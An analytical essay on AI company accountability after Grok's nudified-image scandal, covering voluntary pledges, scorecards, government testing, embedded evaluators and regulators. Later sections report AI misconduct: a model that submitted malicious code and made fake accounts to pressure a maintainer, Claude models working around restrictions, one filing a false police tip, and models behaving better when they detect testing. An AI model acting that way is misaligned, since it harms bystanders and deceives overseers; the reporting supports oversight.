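In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the invitation of the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the companies promised watermarks or other signs of origin so that people could tell when AI had made a realistic picture or recording. A watermark had to identify the service but not the user. The companies also agreed "generally" to protect children, without saying what that involved.

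Labeling the pictures as AI-generated would have done little to help the women Grok undressed in them. The @Grok account had posted the pictures, so anyone reading the thread could already see that an AI had made them.

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies did what they had promised. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, pointed out that the announcement gave no method for holding them to account. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might treat a broken public promise as deception.

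Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, drew up the child safety principles of April 2024 with another non-profit, All Tech Is Human. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten original signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The signatories promised to prevent people from creating and spreading AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Thorn, each company also agreed to publish updates on its progress. Meta (2024) committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate", which lets Meta decide when they apply.

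A month later, 16 companies, including xAI, signed the Seoul commitments. Their main promise was to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. The text mentioned synthetic media only in a list of existing good practices, which included helping users recognise AI-made audio and pictures.

Only the pledge that the White House (2024) announced on 12 September deals directly with intimate images of adults. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models repeatedly during development to guard against sexual abuse images. They also promised to remove nude images from training data, but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Common Crawl, which supplies web data for training, joined them in promising to source data responsibly. Google and Meta didn't make these promises, although the announcement lists other measures by both. It doesn't mention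 xAI or X.

| Pledge | Signatories | On synthetic media | Who checks | Did xAI sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Signs of origin for realistic audio and pictures | Nobody | No |
| Thorn and All Tech Is Human, April 2024 | 10, later 11 | Prevention of AI-made CSAM | Thorn collects companies' own reports | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 | A passing mention of signs of origin | Companies publish their own frameworks | Yes |
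| White House, September 2024 | 6 | Safeguards against sexual images of adults and children | The announcement names nobody | No |

xAI has kept the main promise it made in Seoul, because it published a framework. Two other signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). So xAI has a better record on that promise than Mistral, and the flood of images in January 2026 didn't break it. The pledges that did concern sexual images had no hold on xAI because it never made them. This is a basic weakness of any voluntary pledge, since a company that intends to offer a "spicy mode" has good reason not to sign.

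### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive check of the 2023 pledge. It covers all 16 signatories and divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven per commitment. Each indicator contains a phrase quoted from the pledge.

The researchers then collected what the companies had published up to 31 December 2024, such as policies, technical reports and blog posts. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They scored each of the 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving one point if the company's documents showed that it had done what the indicator required and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

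The two scorers agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%. That isn't very high for a yes-or-no question, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

OpenAI's score on the seventh commitment, research on societal risks, shows how the method works. This commitment has four indicators. OpenAI got a point each for advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. It got none for empowering its trust and safety team, because a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. The score is the share of indicators met:

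score = 3 / 4 = 75%

OpenAI scored highest across all eight commitments, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 52%, though other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%. The companies' individual scores average 52.5% (252 of 480 points).

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that joined in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and the first had only slightly longer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. If they are right, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

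The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and the other eleven companies met none. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but these scores add up to eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%. Theft of model weights matters for intimate images too, because someone who steals an image model can run it without the developer's filters.

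The companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92%, but this figure is misleading because half of them made no audio or image models and the researchers gave them full marks by default. Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so those companies started with an overall score of 13%. If one of them had published nothing, it would still have tied overall with Apple, which had audio and image models and scored zero on watermarking.

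### What a high score means

The study measures disclosure, so a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say so gets a zero. Wang and colleagues accept that security can be a legitimate reason not to disclose, but they think most companies could publish more without any disadvantage to themselves.

A company can also score well while behaving badly, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something that contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and with the clearing house that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Stability AI got the same point for its partnership with Thorn and All Tech Is Human, so joining one pledge counted as evidence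 of keeping another. None of the 30 indicators tests whether a company's model will undress a person in a photograph.

Other observers have judged the same promises differently. The companies had promised that their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, would cover their AI systems. In 2024, a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for bounties, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its scheme or because they read the promise more generously. Stein-Perlman said the promise's wording was so vague that even a bounty excluding many such problems arguably complied.

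Anyone who wants to know more has to ask the companies. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon asking for a statement on its progress towards the White House commitments and a separate pledge about AI in elections, and gave it about a month to reply. In Bovens's terms, the institute was trying to act as a forum, but Amazon had no obligation to answer and risked little more than brief criticism in a report if it didn't.

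### Following up on the child safety principles

The child safety principles have had the most systematic follow-up of the four pledges. Thorn (2025) has published reports on individual companies that include what each company still had to do, so readers can check whether the company did it.

In July 2024 Thorn wrote that Civitai, a site where people share image models, needed to check new models for child safety before hosting them. In October Civitai reported no further progress, citing other priorities. By January 2025 it had detected more than 252,000 prompts that broke its rules, removed 183 models designed to produce CSAM, banned 17,436 accounts and prohibited methods for making nudified images. These are substantial steps, but Thorn still listed the checks on new models as missing. Metaphysic, a smaller company that works with film studios, reported no additional progress in either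 October or January.

Even companies under the same pledge report figures that are hard to compare. Civitai told Thorn that it had sent the clearing house 178 reports of confirmed AI-made abuse images. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, reported 2,822 prompts. The two figures count different things, and Civitai had detected far more prompts than Invoke reported, so Invoke's larger figure doesn't mean it had the bigger problem. Invoke's number was only 73 in October, before it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, so much of the increase may reflect better detection.

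Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first annual report, gives combined results for the participating companies, which blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built for making abuse images, and filtered several training datasets. Thorn states that it relied partly on the companies' own data, which it didn't verify. Companies also don't have to take part in the annual report.

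Thorn is fairly frank about what is still missing. It writes that search engines and model-hosting sites don't consistently remove nudification tools and that filtering CSAM out of training data isn't enough, and it calls for independent testing. But Thorn provides detection software and consulting in this field, so it may find it awkward to criticize potential customers harshly. A company it criticizes can also decline to take part the following year.

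### The image-abuse pledge

Wang and colleagues consider the September 2024 pledge better designed than the one from 2023 because it gives companies different tasks depending on what they do. But the White House announcement included no deadline or reporting requirement. The administration that received the promises left office four months later, and its announcement is now on an archived website. If OpenAI or Adobe failed to keep its promise today, it is hard to say who would be entitled to an explanation.

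Press reports provide some incidental evidence of whether companies kept their commitments. In Reuters' January test, ChatGPT produced no sexualised images, which is consistent with OpenAI's promise to test for and guard against them. But Gemini and Llama produced none either, and Google and Meta hadn't made that promise, so the test doesn't show that the promise made a difference. WIRED found people making bikini pictures with ChatGPT, but this doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's promise, which didn't specify a success rate.

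So there is little evidence that signing made the difference. Google and Meta had other reasons to refuse such requests, including their own usage policies, advertisers and the risk of lawsuits. xAI had at least some of the same reasons but gave them less weight. A pledge may still have helped people inside OpenAI argue for stricter filters, but outsiders cannot see that.

### Later scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes the best-known later scorecard. For its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F. They used evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed.

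Unlike Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute considers harm that people have already done with a company's products. xAI got an F for current harms, and reviewers cited the use of Grok to "nudify people including minors". However, the grade doesn't reflect only harm that has already occurred. Mistral also got an F, and the comments on it concern poor results on safety tests.

The scorecard also gave investors and officials little warning of the scandal over Grok's image generator. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition on 2 December 2025, about three weeks before Musk introduced the edit button. In that edition, xAI got a D and ranked fourth of eight companies. By July it had fallen to seventh of nine, but by then the scandal was widely known.

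This is partly because the institute depends mainly on public information and assumes that official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI was one of four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey, and answering is one of the 37 indicators. The institute also lists xAI's safety framework as last updated in August 2025, although xAI had a newer version dated 30 December. This probably didn't affect the grade much, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to keep up with documents that companies can change whenever they like.

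Axios also points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection has some merit for a bank that adapts a model to its own business, but it is weak for image abuse, because a customer who wants to undress people in photos will not add the controls.

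### Pledges that companies weakened

The July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. As GovAI explained, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. OpenAI's current framework allows it to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, and one reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

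These promises concerned catastrophic risks and wouldn't have prevented the release of Grok's edit button, but they show how long companies keep a voluntary promise once it becomes a burden. A promise that depends on what competitors do is also much harder to check, because an outsider has to establish what the company did, what its rivals did, and whether the rivals' behaviour released the company from its promise.

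The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies also dropped their bans on military uses of their AI. Customers and employees may well have relied on those bans, though a ban in a usage policy isn't quite a pledge to the public.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute objected that each offer depended on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and that nobody had promised to go first. In November Amodei announced a six-week training delay, which was a much smaller step than a pause but one that no pledge required Anthropic to take.

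The 2023 commitments were to remain in effect until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". California's SB 53 covers some of these issues, but not watermarks. The companies and the White House never said who would decide when a commitment had expired. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI without cancelling the commitments, and Wang and colleagues treat them as still in effect.

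### Did the pledges lead to better rules?

Defenders of voluntary pledges reasonably argue that a pledge lets officials see which promises are practical before making them compulsory. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president at Amazon, said the White House commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers, as Transformer reported. On this view, even a weakly enforced pledge may be worthwhile if it becomes the basis for an enforced rule.

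The child safety principles provide a test, because Thorn has described how it tried to turn them into rules. It contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Thorn says its input helped secure requirements that companies document how they remove CSAM from their training data and treat CSAM as a systemic risk, the code's term for the most serious kind of risk.

The first of these fits the defenders' argument well. Companies that had signed the principles were already filtering their datasets and reporting on it, so they could hardly say that doing so was impossible. The second seems to have achieved less than it suggests. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code names four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic. These are the same four that OpenAI's legal framework covers, and they don't include CSAM. Companies must also go through a process to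 identify other systemic risks, and they may add CSAM then, but this leaves much more to their judgement.

The pledge's contribution is also uncertain. The account comes from Thorn, which has an interest in showing that its work mattered. Thorn was one of several civil society groups that advised on the code, and it might have won the same wording even if no company had signed the pledge. The pledge probably helped, since it gave Thorn a year of information about what companies could do, but nobody can separate its effect from that of ordinary lobbying.

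Thorn has also tried to turn the principles into a technical standard. It led the effort to set up a working group at the IEEE, an engineering standards body, and in September 2025 the group voted to put a draft to a ballot. A standard would still be voluntary unless a law or contract required it, but Thorn hopes it will let outside auditors check companies against a common text. The original principles don't provide for such audits.

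The strongest argument for turning pledges into rules is that rules can apply to companies that never signed the pledge. xAI cited the EU code when it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, but it did not add child sexual abuse material.

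## What does cooperation with governments check?

The voluntary pledges mostly left companies to report on themselves. A testing agreement goes further because it lets outside specialists use a model and try to make it do dangerous things. xAI has had such an agreement with the US government since May 2026, but the agreement is about threats to national security.

### Who gets access, and to what

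xAI signed with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) four months after Grok flooded X with sexualised images. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with CAISI since August 2024, under agreements that it has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can test a model before and after its public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other parts of government may join in, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

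NIST's announcement doesn't list those evaluations or explain who decides what to publish. It says the agreements are meant to share information, give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do, and drive "voluntary product improvements". So if a test reveals a problem, CAISI can tell the company and the rest of the government, and the company decides what to do about it.

Testing a model without its safeguards makes sense for weapons. A government wants to know the worst the model could help someone do if they stole it or found a way around the safeguards, and refusals would hide that. For image abuse, this kind of test is almost useless. Nobody doubted that Grok could draw a woman in a bikini. Testers need to know whether it would refuse to do so with a stranger's photograph, and they can only find out by testing the product people use, with its safeguards on.

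The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' consent, since it isn't a regulator and can't stop a release, but it publishes a good deal. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both OpenAI models broke into its toughest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, which had no safeguards, faced no active defenders and got some extra access through a setup error. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. None of the pledges had arranged for a government body to check a company's claim about its product and publish the findings, as the institute did here.

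### Hacking, pathogens and pictures

NIST's announcement repeatedly mentions national security but doesn't mention sexual images. The agreement with xAI may be flexible enough to cover them, but nothing NIST has said about it suggests that CAISI is testing whether Grok undresses people in images.

The British institute studies a wider range of risks, including hacking, biological and chemical misuse, and whether models stay under human control. It also worked with Oxford researchers on a June 2026 study of persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* by Hackenburg and colleagues. When the British government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it also announced a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office. One of that team's subjects was the use of AI to make sexual images of children, so the institute has at least declared an interest in part of the problem.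 The description of the team didn't include strangers using AI to undress adults in images without their consent, and the institute's most prominent publications in 2026 have been about other subjects.

A government institute may reasonably leave cheap tests to outsiders and spend its time on those they can't do. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon takes secret knowledge and people with security clearance, and only governments have much of either. Reuters, by contrast, needed only its own reporters to test Grok.

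Reuters got no substantive explanation from xAI, but a company finds it harder to ignore an agency whose support it wants. A government tester could also have asked for records that no newspaper had, such as those of refused requests. Outsiders can't lawfully test for sexual images of children, so the argument that outside testing is cheap fails where the harm is worst.

### What follows a bad result

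The US government has stronger powers than its testing agreements suggest. In June 2026 Anthropic shut down two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a government order. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, reports that the government was responding to a risk of jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards), and that Anthropic complied even though it considered the risk minimal.

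The federal government could treat a weak safeguard as urgent enough to take a product away from its users. In early January, Grok undressed people in images without any jailbreak. The two cases were presumably handled differently because the government offices involved had different views of what a failure could lead to.

The British institute can't order companies to do anything, but its findings can embarrass them. In July it was testing Mythos 5 for hacking ability, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In October it published an investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own assessment, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This is quite close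 to accountability in Bovens's sense, because an outside body described what had gone wrong and the company answered in public and in detail. But the institute was running the test, so it already knew what had happened and didn't need Anthropic to admit anything.

### Testers who move into the office

In the autumn of 2026 two companies also began to let private assessors work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the reasoning. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, when a dangerous model may already have been in use inside the company for months. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave better than usual. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to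 alarms.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, was concerned with loss of control, but its point about procedures also applies fairly well to Grok. A test of the image model alone would not have covered the edit button or the public replies.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. In September, the company had promised stronger outside assessment. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary pledge, whose signatories promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but couldn't publish everything, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their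 conclusions. Evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

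Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The access it announced on 16 November was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed subject, and the terms differ.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that is for internal use only. They may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff members but doesn't pay them. Transluce says this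 isn't employee-like access.

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce can therefore appeal to people above the managers whose work it is checking, though they are still inside the OpenAI group.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo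 can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a planned test of its monitoring | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
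| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | As above; what employees say needs confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation | As above; nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training by looking inside the model | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will publish some findings |

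None of these assessments covers what customers do to other people. Transluce researches child safety elsewhere, but not in its work at OpenAI.

### Are they independent enough?

Several safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken its word. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired that autumn, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise".

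OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, was glad that OpenAI had started the programme without being forced to, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

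The Grok case suggests that the dispute over Slack is important. An assessor working at xAI's offices with access to internal messages might have found the safety teams' reported warnings about sexual images before Christmas, whereas one who could see only selected models and approved staff might well have missed them.

Another difficulty is the delay before findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. Security researchers routinely allow this time because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay suits a harm that hasn't happened yet, but if an assessor found that a product on sale was undressing people in photographs, potential victims wouldn't know to take their photographs down until the finding was published.

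### What the public gets to read

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was one test of how much an assessor can publish. It examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions had occurred, and list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

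*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains what readers lose when they see only the public version of a company's report. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but still short of double. This was true, but it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.3 times. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

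That assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, so much of it took place before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. The redactions may become narrower now that METR has people on site, but it's too early to say.

An assessor can still change what a company says about itself without publishing all the evidence. In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as they had discussed. METR published its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. Readers could therefore see that an outsider had objected and what happened next, which they usually can't when a company consults experts privately.

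Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. Anthropic declined on 4 December. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that this was no reason to keep it from a committee responsible for scrutiny.

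Byrne's committee can question the company and judge its answers in public, so it meets Bovens's requirements for a forum, though its sanctions may be too weak. Anthropic's reluctance is understandable, because it worries about competitors and a committee can leak. But the company introduced outside evaluators to be publicly accountable for things it couldn't publish. If only Anthropic and its chosen evaluator, METR, may see the evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR has probably earned a fair amount of trust, but no voter or legislature appointed it.

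### A false tip to the police

All these arrangements depend on companies noticing and admitting what goes wrong when nobody else is watching. In October, for example, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had found Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

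In one of these actions, during Anthropic's own testing in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved killings. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. The police department learned about it roughly two months later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

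Anthropic handled this better than many companies would have. It searched for such incidents, published them, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But the people affected had no part in the process until Anthropic was ready. The two months include the time Anthropic took to notice, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay came from poor monitoring and how much from deliberation.

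California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would probably not have helped, because a spam tip is far less serious than the catastrophes the law was written for. Even a false tip that sent detectives after an innocent man might not have qualified. For most harm a model could do to a stranger, the company still decides when to tell that person.

### When to report a user

When a customer is dangerous, the AI company has to decide whether to call the police. American providers must report child sexual abuse material, but other reports are mostly voluntary.

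In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed whether to alert the police, but the company decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Days after the shooting, the Wall Street Journal reported the staff discussion. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have referred the account to the police under the new ones.

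The decision was harder to make at the time than it looks now. A company with hundreds of millions of users will see an enormous number of violent stories, jokes and fantasies, and almost none of the people who write them will hurt anyone. A low threshold for contacting the police would send officers to many innocent people's doors and discourage people from telling a chatbot about thoughts they might otherwise talk through. It is harder to defend the fact that OpenAI set the threshold, applied it and kept the result to itself until people had died. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting, and the public learned of the earlier decision from the newspaper.

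A company usually has better evidence of intimate image abuse than of planned violence. A violent conversation may be fiction, but a request to undress a named colleague in an attached photograph is often the abuse itself. The company also has the user's account and the finished picture on its servers. Yet the optional police reports in xAI's safety framework don't cover image abuse. Neither xAI nor X has published how many users it reported over images of adults, or what it does when an image is illegal in the victim's country but legal in the user's.

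### The government as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and they can refuse to buy a product without proving anything in court. But in January 2026, while California, Arizona and several foreign regulators were opening investigations into Grok, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add it to its networks.

*The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, by Branch of the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the government should have suspended its use of Grok. The argument rests on the government's own rules. Under guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agencies are supposed to assess the risks of an AI system before they use it, keep checking afterwards, and stop using it if new evidence reveals a risk they can't adequately reduce.

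Branch then argues that the images were such evidence. More than 30 public-interest groups had warned the White House about Grok's safety months earlier, and in February 2025 Musk had invited users to post their "best unhinged" sexual content made with Grok. In Branch's view, a vendor whose safeguards fail this predictably, and whose claimed fixes fail outside tests, can't show that its product is under control. He says a pause would need no new law, and its purpose would be to give the agencies time to find out whether xAI met their standards, not to punish the company. He adds that the federal government is the largest technology buyer in the world, so other buyers take its purchases as a sign that a product is acceptable.

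The government's position has to be inferred mainly from its actions. Hegseth said the Defense Department would soon put leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network", which suggests that fast adoption was the priority. Branch expects defenders of Grok to argue that a pause would weaken the United States against other countries and punish a company for its politics, and that every language model has flaws. He replies that agencies routinely drop vendors that fail their standards, and that flaws in other products don't excuse Grok's.

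Branch makes a strong case that agencies had the authority to pause. His claim that they were obliged to is weaker, because the guidance leaves each agency to judge whether it can adequately reduce a risk. An agency that uses Grok to summarise documents could say that image editing on X has little to do with its work. But it would still have to explain why it trusts the vendor's other safeguards. A customer that never asks about them gives up one of the few ways to put pressure on a vendor without a new law.

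### Targets agreed with a regulator

A regulator can also negotiate with a company instead of punishing it. X agreed targets with Ofcom for handling users' reports of suspected hate and terror content, and sent its first quarterly report in the autumn of 2026. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, Ofcom found that X was reviewing users' reports faster, but it still doubted how well X was removing illegal posts.

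Those two results are compatible, because a moderator who looks at a post within hours and wrongly leaves it up has still met a target for speed. Still, X has to send figures to a body that can question them, which is more than any of the voluntary pledges required. The targets don't cover intimate images, and Ofcom is dealing with Grok in a separate investigation.

The European Commission made a similar arrangement in July, when it approved X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X wrote the plan, as it writes its own policies, but the Commission had to approve it, and X can't change the law that sets its duties.

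## What have regulators and new bans achieved?

Regulators can question a company whether or not it has agreed to cooperate. Ofcom, the British media regulator, and the European Commission both opened cases about Grok in January 2026, and both can impose large fines. Neither had decided its case by early December. Legislators acted faster, and by then Minnesota and the European Union both had bans on nudification tools in force. xAI had gone to court to block Minnesota's ban.

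### Where the investigations stand

The table lists the main official responses to Grok's images outside the courts, with times counted to 5 December 2026.

| Who | Legal basis | Opened | Findings | Sanction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Powers to block online services | 10 and 11 January 2026 | Indonesian ministers called such images a serious violation of human rights | Temporary blocks on Grok | Two to three weeks |
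| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January | A fault in X's age checks, since fixed; nothing yet on intimate images | None | Almost 11 months so far |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Federal privacy law | 15 January | Report in June | Cannot impose fines | Five months to the report |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | None yet | None | Over 10 months so far |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | 3 February | None known | None known | 10 months so far |
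| French prosecutors | Criminal law | January | Suspicions about Musk's motives | None known | About 11 months so far |

Ofcom moved quickly at first. It contacted X on Monday 5 January, gave it until Friday to say how it was protecting British users, and opened a formal investigation the following Monday (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom judges whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took suitable steps to keep people from seeing it, and removed it swiftly. It doesn't rule on individual posts. X must also update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service, a duty that closely fits the case of the edit button.

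X also has to answer Ofcom's questions, unlike those from CBS News or Reuters. It risks a fine if its answers are late, incomplete or wrong. According to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced on 17 February that its researchers would test Grok on X using their own accounts and devices.

In October Ofcom set aside one part of its investigation into X. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography that X was supposed to keep from children. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom did not decide whether X had broken the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, which had started the investigation. The clearest published result so far therefore concerns a different problem.

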